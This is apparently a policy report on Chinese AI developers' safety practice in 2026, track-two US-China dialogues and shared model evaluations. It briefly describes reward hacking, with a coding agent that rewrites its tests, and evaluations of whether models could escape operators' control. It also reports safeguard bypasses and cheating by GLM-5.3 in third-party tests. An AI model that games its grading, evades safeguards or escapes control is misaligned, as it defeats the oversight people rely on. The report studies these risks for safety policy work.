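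Tencent also wrote an 81-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Thorbecke calls it the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent (2026) had promised to release the weights and system cards within days of the launch. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights came out on 20 November with a safety evaluation card. Tencent was clearly imitating American developers, who made the system card a standard format, but that does not explain why it wanted one in 2026 and not earlier.

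In its press release for Hy4, Tencent emphasised cyber and biological safeguards, which can reduce the risk of misuse. It also advertised the model's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and said that Hy4 had already optimised the infrastructure for training smaller models. Such progress can add to the risk of losing control of AI systems.

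In August, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October, its research unit, Seed, announced a separate Alignment & Preparedness team and advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed promised the team computing power comparable to what the groups building its frontier models get, and said it would seek independent testing. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim that no other Chinese frontier laboratory had such a department.

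Seed gave a commercial reason for the team, saying that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. But it said this in a recruitment post, where it was trying to make the work sound important. There are also signs of Western influence. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's word for its work on severe risks, and an office in San Jose can hire from American laboratories. Whether Seed fills the ten posts and provides the computing power will be better evidence of how serious it is than the advertisement.

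Commercial incentives explain one of DeepSeek's changes particularly well. In October, Concordia AI covered the company's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to earn its training reward without doing the intended work. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Customers do not want such an agent, so even a developer that never thinks about catastrophe has good reason to fix the problem. The work is still relevant to loss of control, because a model that has learned to fool its graders is harder to supervise.

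Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek also hired an outside evaluator to examine whether V4 Pro might escape its operators' control. Pressure from customers is a less convincing explanation for this. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so buyers should have less influence over it than over Moonshot or Z.ai. The state, or the curiosity of DeepSeek's own researchers, seems a better guess.

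Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that Alibaba's closed releases were a business decision. A company that closes one model to earn revenue can release the next one openly to gain market share, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.8.

### Why so much changed at once

Several companies acted within about four months, which is some evidence for a common cause. The simplest explanation is that the models had become more dangerous. A developer has no reason to filter hacking requests or delay a release over hacking risk if its model cannot hack, but by the summer the best Chinese models could attack small networks. If this explanation is right, much of the change would have happened without outside help.

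Chinese researchers were concerned about AI safety long before the companies changed their practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It also notes that senior Chinese figures took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, and in a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, against about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), although most of the research groups are at universities. Because the concern had existed for years, it cannot explain why the companies acted when they did, but it may explain why they had people to hire and methods to use.

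The effect of outside engagement is hard to assess for a similar reason. Years of summits, joint statements and visits could have helped bring about all of these changes or none of them. Funders of those meetings can plausibly claim some influence, but they have no comparison group. The effect of an outside test of a named model is easier to trace, because a later change can be matched to a published criticism, though the doubt about Moonshot's motives applies there too.

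Foreign customers might influence Chinese developers' safety practice more than Chinese customers do. Graylin reports that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, while text models earn little at home. If banks or governments in Europe began to ask for dangerous-capability results before buying, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to produce them. A documented case of a sale lost for lack of such results would give a funder evidence that this is happening and not just plausible.

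### What became of earlier promises

Past promises are useful evidence because we can check whether companies kept them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have published frameworks, though they have since weakened their promises to pause. Z.ai still had not published one in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral also signed, and the Future of Life Institute is still urging it to publish a full framework.

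In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge through an industry alliance that works with CAICT, the state-linked think tank. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models by attacking them, and being more transparent. The wording is so loose that nearly any company could claim to have complied. Most signatories probably already had a safety team when they signed, if a team that screens content for forbidden topics counts. If only a standalone department for frontier risks counts, the newspaper's claim about Seed implies that no Chinese frontier laboratory had one until October 2026. DeepSeek, which had promised to test its models, got an F for risk assessment 18 months after the pledge.

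The Seoul text named a document and a date, so anyone could see that Z.ai had missed the deadline, but nobody could enforce it. CAICT has a little more influence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT's central role in national standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. A certificate is worth more than a signature on a pledge because a company can show it to customers and officials. How much the testing helps with catastrophic risk depends on whether it covers severe dangers and whether CAICT would publish a bad result for a national champion.

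### Compliance or conviction

After attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin believed that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts said that regulators cared mainly about whether AI output obeyed the state's content rules, and that loss of control was hardly a priority for the laboratories. The Future of Life Institute more bluntly calls a strategy of deferring entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks "complete passivity".

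Concordia AI is more hopeful. In September it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Over the following weeks, Concordia covered the changes at Z.ai, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Paul Triolo, who wrote about the Shanghai conference alongside Graylin, also saw a major change in thinking since 2025 and a growing network of Chinese institutions that can evaluate frontier models.

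Both sides have weaknesses. Graylin relied on unnamed people at one event, and some of them were arguing that American chip limits leave less computing power for testing, which gave them a reason to say they lacked the resources for safety work. Concordia knows the field much better, but it co-wrote China's best-known risk management framework and may be inclined to notice progress. The two also disagree partly because Graylin wrote before most of the changes happened.

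Z.ai's record doesn't fit either reading well. Its August delay came before the new framework, and no published rule seems to have required the delay, which counts against the compliance reading. But Z.ai also went 16 months without publishing a document it had promised, which counts against the hopeful reading. Probably most companies do what regulators ask, and a few go further when a particular model worries them or when they expect a rule. Framework 3.0 will help settle the question because it explicitly adds loss of control. If compliance is the main motive, Chinese developers should start reporting on loss of control during 2027, with the companies closest to the state going first. If they report only on cyber and biological misuse, either the framework has little influence or the companies are responding to something else.

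### Requiring safety frameworks by law

If compliance drives most practice, the obvious way to improve it is to change the rules. So far, the Chinese rules on severe risks are mostly guidance. The first AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). The revised Cybersecurity Law includes a new article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it creates no new binding duties for developers.

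Technical standards are moving faster than statutes. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, and a way to assess how mature a company's safety capability is, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. A later report proposed eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene. China's ban on AI partners for minors indicates that Beijing is willing to prohibit a use outright when it cares enough about the harm.

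A stronger proposal would make frontier safety frameworks mandatory. Every developer above some level of capability would have to write one, run the tests it requires before release, and show the results to a regulator.

Planned legislation gives China an opening to raise safety practice. Thorbecke reports that officials recently announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and Chinese scholars have been circulating drafts. One draft from 2025 proposes whistleblower protections, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The Future of Life Institute faults all three Chinese companies in its index for lacking a whistleblowing policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have written a safety framework that could serve as a template. Western experience suggests that legal deadlines improve at least the written frameworks. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI,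 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Even xAI, which failed overall, got a better grade for its framework than any Chinese company.

The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so the company's thresholds had no practical force. Other Western frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release, so a Chinese law that copied Western frameworks would mainly produce documents.

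China would also need somebody to check the results. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, but he sees little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand a company's private model before release. The lab also builds its own models, so it would be inspecting its competitors. TC260's safety working group has a vice-chair from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a duty to assess risk could easily become another duty to filter political content. Companies might also file their frameworks confidentially, and foreigners would then learn little from them.

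Outsiders can do very little about whether such a law passes, because Beijing's legislative timetable does not depend on foreign grants. They have a better chance of improving what it contains. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 40 per cent chance of requiring frameworks within three years whatever foreigners do. If good technical help raises the chance that such a law includes measurable thresholds from 20 to 30 per cent, the adoption gain is 0.4 × 10, or four percentage points. That is small, but the help might cost no more than a few salaries, and the law would cover every large developer in the country. Useful contributions could include:

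- tests that turn a phrase such as "serious help with a biological weapon" into a score that a regulator can check;
- an honest account, in Chinese, of where Western frameworks failed and which clauses companies later weakened;
- model wording on who may halt a release, and how soon a company must report a crossed threshold;
- a public tracker that compares each company's framework with what it then releases.

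The first three would have to reach Chinese drafters before the text is settled, preferably through Chinese colleagues, since visible foreign sponsorship could discredit a clause. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to win little support and recommended starting with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. That advice is partly out of date because official Chinese policy now names loss of control, so an outsider can quote Framework 3.0 instead of a Western think tank.

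### What is cheap to shift

A company can publish the results of tests it has already run at almost no expense, though they may embarrass it. Hiring an outside evaluator to examine one flagship model costs little compared with training it, and delaying the release of weights by two weeks loses little revenue. Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai have now done these things, so a grant to encourage them would mostly pay for what they already do. Developers that have not started are better candidates for a grant, and they can no longer object that no Chinese company does this.

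Filtering training data has somewhat greater drawbacks for developers. Moonshot's model kept the general coding skills that most customers pay for, but filtering makes open models less useful to security firms that use them for defence, and those firms may switch to a developer that doesn't filter. Outsiders could reduce these drawbacks by working out which data to remove with the least damage to ordinary skills, particularly in biology, where fewer customers need the dangerous knowledge.

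Chinese developers would be hard to persuade to keep weights closed permanently. Many of them gained their foreign users by releasing open weights, and President Xi presented openness as national strategy at the Shanghai conference. Concordia AI concluded that the October export controls did not mean the end of open weights. A funder who pushes for permanent closure is working against both company revenue and state policy, whereas a longer delay before releasing the few most dangerous models would conflict much less with either.

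Changes inside companies look the hardest to make. Whistleblower protection and a safety team with the power to stop a launch take authority away from the executives who would have to approve them, and the frontier leaders have not managed these well either. Closely monitoring AI agents that do a company's own research uses scarce computing power and may slow the work. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is doing this monitoring, so they could pay for it for years without learning whether anything had changed.

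## Track-two dialogues: what they cost and what they achieve

Nobody at a track-two dialogue can commit a government or a company, so participants can only take home what they learn and try to persuade someone with the power to act on it. It is hard to tell whether dialogues have ever changed what a developer does. But they cost little compared with most attempts to influence China, so they could be worth funding even if such changes are rare.

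### How a meeting could change a decision

Suppose a funder wants Chinese developers to test for biological risks before they publish a model's weights. An organiser, usually a think tank, a university or a small non-profit, invites 20 to 40 people to a private meeting of two or three days. Nobody may quote anyone by name afterwards, so people can admit to problems. A British tester explains how her institute runs such a test. A Chinese researcher objects that no company in Beijing would delay a launch long enough to run it, and they work out a shorter version. The researcher goes home and describes the shorter test to a friend who works on model releases. The friend persuades her manager, and the company runs the test before its next launch.

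The idea can also reach companies through a ministry. The researcher briefs an official, the official puts the test into guidance, and the companies comply. This route covers more companies, but it takes longer and more people can reject the idea.

Any of these steps can fail. Organisers like to invite senior people, who may know little about testing. People who do know about testing may have no influence at home, or may worry about looking like messengers for foreigners. A manager may like the idea and then drop it as the launch date gets close.

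R. David Edelman, a former American official who now takes part in a dialogue, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that these meetings also let experts explore where two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials rely on outsiders for some of their ideas because they don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question.

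### The main series

Edelman's own dialogue is the longest-running of the well-known ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held it since 2019. It deals with AI and national security, especially the danger that AI could draw the two countries into a war that neither intended. That subject is important but has little to do with how DeepSeek or Alibaba tests a model. Ryan Hass, another participant and former official, says that progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. He may well be right, but that leaves a funder with no easy way to tell a slow period from a dialogue that has stopped being useful.

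The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to developers' concerns. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, holds them to bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Participants first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Meetings in Venice and Shanghai followed.

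Sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their risk management framework, which also sets red lines. This is about the strongest public evidence that a track-two meeting influenced a document Chinese testers use. It is not very strong, because Chinese officials were setting "red lines" to protect farmland and forests long before anyone applied the term to AI.

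Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied these talks at the research group GovAI, cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 track-two dialogues between China and the West. Many of them publish little. In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed one in which people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu took no part, so only the Western side included people who build frontier models.

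### What they cost

The best cost figures are for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a page in the Packard Foundation's grants database, lists $300,000 for them in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the Safe AI Forum two grants totaling $1,167,513, according to *Safe AI Forum*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which copies funders' records. The site also lists a $580,000 grant from 2024, which may be one of those two.

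Without that extra grant, the total is about $1.6 million. The same page lists Open Philanthropy grants of $224,000 to the London company Conjecture for a technical safety programme and $4.5 million towards Lighthaven, an events venue in California. The dialogues' organiser has therefore received about seven times as much as the technical programme and a little over a third as much as the venue. Some of the money paid for the Safe AI Forum's other policy work, so dividing the total by the number of meetings would overstate what a meeting costs. A workable assumption is that one serious meeting and its preparation cost $300,000, the amount Packard gave for the whole of 2025.

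The participants' time may be worth more than the money spent on the meeting. If 30 people each spend four days on it, including travel, that adds up to 120 working days, or about half of a person's working year. This matters little if the participants are retired ambassadors, but if ten of them are among the few people who can design a dangerous-capability evaluation, the meeting takes 40 days away from that work.

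### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Organisers often justify these costs by pointing to official diplomacy, so it helps to know what the two governments have done.

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and there was no second session. The White House and the State Department sent technology specialists, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. Chinese officials spent part of the meeting protesting against American technology restrictions. Hass calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

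In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this statement to the Geneva talks. That fits poorly with Hass's description of the talks, though a bad first meeting can still show officials which topic is worth pursuing.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026. When Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to open a dialogue, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks.

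They took about 18 weeks. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, and ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Using the trade mechanism matters because the same two negotiators now handle AI safety and tariffs on a shared agenda.

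The presidents met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They also differ slightly on timing, with the next exchange promised "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

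It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there on 19 November. But on AI safety, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions only a general call by Xi for closer coordination. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives Bessent's account of the agreement on military decisions. Neither mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange, officials may have met quietly, or the exchange may not have happened. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

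The new commitments also lack detail. Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The governments have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an older emergency phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

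Even through a well-staffed channel, governments can only share what they know. If a Chinese company's agents got out of a test environment and the company didn't report it, Beijing would have nothing to pass on. The channel would do more for safety practice if it led each government to require prompt reports from its own developers. Neither government has announced a reporting requirement tied to the channel.

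### How much credit unofficial talks deserve

Track-two participants discussed most of these ideas before governments took them up, but so did many other people, and the governments had their own reasons for adopting them.

| Official step | What unofficial talks may have added | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Suggested topics and contacts | Biden and Xi wanted to steady relations and had agreed on talks the previous November |
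| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Years of discussion about AI and nuclear weapons | American policy already required human control, and the promise cost neither side much |
| Decision to talk, May 2026 | Public calls for talks by Chinese experts | Alarm over Mythos, and both leaders' wish for a result from the summit |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A proposal by a Tsinghua participant in May | Hotlines are a standard remedy, and AI companies also wanted incident reporting |
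| Military agreement, November 2026 | Tsinghua scholars' advice to build on the nuclear statement | It extended an existing promise and left the details open |

The incident channel is the best case for track two. On 12 May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who represents the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue in public, called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted narrow cooperation where both countries clearly faced the same risk. Four months later, the two countries agreed on almost exactly that. But the Americans proposed the channel, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had recommended something similar in the same week as Xiao. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, on 23 September. Bessent had announced his proposal three days earlier, so Amodei's speech cannot have prompted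 it, though private lobbying might have.

The decision to talk seems to have a more obvious cause in Anthropic's Mythos, which had shown in April how good AI was becoming at finding security flaws. In the week of the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. Bessent's stated aim of keeping such models from non-state actors fits the same worry. Chinese experts had been asking for a dialogue since at least January, when Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for one at Davos, but the governments moved only after Mythos, which seems to have made the issue urgent.

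Both leaders also had something to gain from appearing to act. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while his Treasury Secretary was proposing a new channel. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) argues that Xi's talk of human control let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi's main requests that week included looser chip controls. An incident channel suits both men because they can announce it as an achievement without obliging any company in either country to slow down.

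As a rough estimate, unofficial talks might have raised the chance of an incident channel in 2026 by five to ten percentage points, and of the May decision by one or two. Someone who has sat in the meetings might reasonably give higher figures. But even if the talks deserved full credit for everything in the official record, they would have achieved only a little of what a funder of Chinese safety practice wants, because just one item concerns what developers do before a launch. That item is a planned exchange of best practices for testing models. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said he expected the exchange in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations.

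### The scientists' meetings of the Cold War

The question of how much credit track-two dialogues deserve is an old one. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The meeting grew into the Pugwash conferences, which gave American and Soviet scientists a regular place to talk and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied Pugwash and similar groups in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet archives and interviews that became available only after the Cold War.

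Missile defence is one of his main cases. In the mid-1960s, Soviet leaders thought defences against incoming missiles were obviously good. American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that these defences were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's. As late as June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected this argument when the American defence secretary made it. Soviet scientists who had heard the argument at unofficial meetings helped spread it in Moscow, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

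The case offers some support for track two, but the treaty has other possible explanations. Moscow's own system was expensive and did not work well. The United States had also started building one, which gave Soviet leaders a practical reason to want limits. The scientists probably mattered, since leaders needed a respectable argument for changing their minds, but even with the archives open, nobody can say whether the treaty would have come a year later without them or not at all. People who fund AI dialogues have no such archives, so they should expect to remain unsure of the effects for a long time.

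A funder can learn more from Evangelista's explanation of when the scientists succeeded than from asking how much they achieved. Power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that most people with a new idea could not reach anyone able to act on it, but a scientist with access to a leader could change policy quickly. In the United States, people with new ideas could easily get a hearing but had trouble getting those ideas adopted. China is more like the Soviet Union in this respect, so small meetings with a few well-connected people are a better choice than large conferences.

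The comparison is weaker for company practice. The Soviet state owned its bombs, so a leader who changed his mind could decide what happened to them. Edelman notes that no state has a monopoly on AI. A persuaded minister still has to get dozens of private companies to change their practices, and several may know more about the subject than the ministry does.

Unofficial contacts can also do damage by giving one side a false idea of what the other will accept. In late 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests. He believed this would be enough, partly because of what an American negotiator and Kennedy's science adviser had said in private conversations, but the United States was asking for eight to ten. Khrushchev had overcome opposition at home to make the offer and felt the Americans had misled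 him. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests. A similar misunderstanding could arise if a Chinese participant in an AI dialogue went home believing that the United States would drop a chip control in return for a promise on AI testing.

### How dialogues fail

Political disputes can stop track-two dialogues. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended official talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Unofficial meetings are less exposed to such disputes, but participants still need visas and their employers' permission.

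Governments sometimes send the wrong people to these dialogues. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the subject was technical, but diplomats who specialised in relations with America led the Chinese delegation. The new dialogue could repeat the mistake with trade negotiators. Bessent and He can agree that both countries should exchange testing methods, but someone who has run the tests will have to say which methods are worth exchanging.

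Sometimes developers refuse to meet at all. In July 2026, a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on its first trip of this kind in seven years. It met officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but some of the leading technology companies declined to meet it. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, quotes the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, as calling this "itself a data point". Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy.

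The refusal is limited evidence about access to Chinese laboratories. The commission writes a report to Congress on China as a security problem, and its members arrived while the US government was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. Lawyers in any country would have advised a company against the meeting. In the same month, leaders of Chinese laboratories spoke privately to Graylin around the Shanghai AI conference. Access seems to depend heavily on who is asking and what they will do with the answers, so an independent scientist could get a meeting that a congressional adviser could not.

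Critics worry most that talk will take the place of change. Kimmel sets out their case fairly, although he favours dialogue. China gains from long negotiations when it prefers the status quo. Both governments may want to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue gives them something to announce at a summit and makes each look responsible. Words such as "secure and controllable" may mean protecting users to one side and protecting the state's own technology to the other. China also has a poor record of keeping its promises. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage, but the agreement soon broke down, partly because neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

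Kimmel replies that governments can leave export controls to the economic channels and stop expecting to agree about censorship. They could begin with simple exchanges of information about risks that threaten both countries. This is partly persuasive, because neither government wants a terrorist to build a pathogen, so each has a reason to take part honestly. But it does not answer the charge that dialogue can become a substitute for action, even when everyone is sincere. A company that sends a scientist to a meeting on red lines can mention the meeting whenever anyone asks about safety, and may then feel less pressure to run a test.

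Participants disagree about what talks can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in track-two work on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. With only 13 respondents, all found through Kimmel's own contacts or referrals, the survey cannot show which group is right. But people in the track-two group write grant applications for dialogues, so a funder should discount their forecasts somewhat.

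When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked near the top, along with biosecurity controls on models and risks from non-state actors. A developer can also act on these subjects by itself, without waiting for a treaty.

### Designing a dialogue that reaches developers

Organisers should start with the guest list. A good dialogue on developers' practice needs people who can delay a launch or add a test, or who report directly to someone who can. Such people are easier to find than they were a year ago. ByteDance's Seed is hiring for its safety team, and somebody at Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3. An organiser could ask them what they would like to learn and build the meeting around their answers before booking a venue or inviting anyone famous. An invitation from a Chinese host and a scientist they respect will probably work better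 than one from anyone connected with Congress.

The subject should be small enough for a company to act on within a few months. "Loss of control" is too big. "How long should a developer hold back weights after a model completes a simulated network attack?" is about right, and so is the question of which biology data to filter. Participants could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, which the official channel will need. Xiao has suggested parallel scenario exercises, in which teams in each country work through the same imagined emergency and compare what they did. That would let people practise together without sharing a model. (There are legal limits on what Americans can share or pay for, so a lawyer should see the agenda early.)

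Hass's advice for the official talks applies here too. Both sides should settle the agenda and what they expect from the meeting before anyone travels. They should also choose two or three people to continue the work afterwards, because people forget and a company's next launch may be months away.

Suppose an ordinary dialogue has a 20 per cent chance of drawing someone with influence over a given developer's releases. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that this person leaves with a change the company could make, a 50 per cent chance that they raise it with their managers, and a 20 per cent chance that the managers then adopt something they would not have adopted otherwise. The dialogue would then have a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, chance of changing a practice at that developer. At $300,000 a meeting, the expected cost would be $30 million for each changed practice.

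If the organiser secures the right person first, the first figure rises to 80 per cent, and if the meeting addresses a problem the company already worries about, the third rises to 75 per cent. The gain becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or six points, and the cost falls to $5 million. If the same meeting gave five developers those odds, the cost would be $1 million. All of these inputs are guesses, and the organiser has little control over the last one, whether managers do something new. But who attends still makes a very large difference if any of the inputs is halved or doubled.

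Organisers can also gather better evidence of a dialogue's effects than exists for Pugwash. Before the first meeting, they can record what each company does now and which change the meeting is meant to bring about, then check for that change after six months and again after a year. If more companies want to come than there is room for, half could attend the first meeting and the rest a second one six months later. With so few companies, chance would still affect the comparison, but it would give the funder some evidence of whether the dialogue worked.

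Funders could pay for two meetings and make a third depend on the results. If, by the end of the second meeting, no developer has sent anyone who works on releases, the series may still be good for diplomacy, but money meant for safety practice should go elsewhere.

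## What shared evaluations can and cannot show

Shared evaluations appeal to funders who want to know what their money did, because a test produces a score that other people can try to reproduce, while a dialogue can please everyone involved without producing anything to measure. A score's value depends on who ran the test, which version of the model they had, and whether the developer could still change anything when the result arrived. There are four main arrangements. The costs in the table are rough estimates that assume $200,000 a year for each tester.

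| Arrangement | Access needed | Rough cost | What it can change at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test a published model | The weights, which anyone can download | $100,000 | The next model, if somebody reacts |
| A developer invites a tester before release | An unreleased version, preferably with safeguards off | $100,000, plus days or weeks of delay | The release itself |
| Two institutes run the same test in parallel | A common method, and a model that both can obtain | $500,000 | How easily the company or its government can dismiss the result |
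| Countries recognise each other's results | Inspection of each other's laboratories | Years of officials' time | The cost of testing, since one test serves two markets |

### Outsiders testing a published model

Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, and at least four groups measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability within about two months of Z.ai releasing the weights. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September 2026 and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Later that month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found that the same tricks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

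In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on carrying out 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model refused none and completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026) describes this in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* as Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

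A fifth cyber test of GLM-5.3 would add little. None of these four covered biology, so a funder who wants to test published models should probably start there.

Staff account for most of the cost of a shared evaluation. The British and American institutes allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) for each attack on their simulated network. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai charges at most $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.3, so ten attempts of that length would cost no more than $4,400. Testers who want full control have to run the model on their own hardware, as Irregular did for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would need ten 80-gigabyte chips to hold it.

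Testing a model through the company's servers can limit which tests evaluators can run. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, on which it scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

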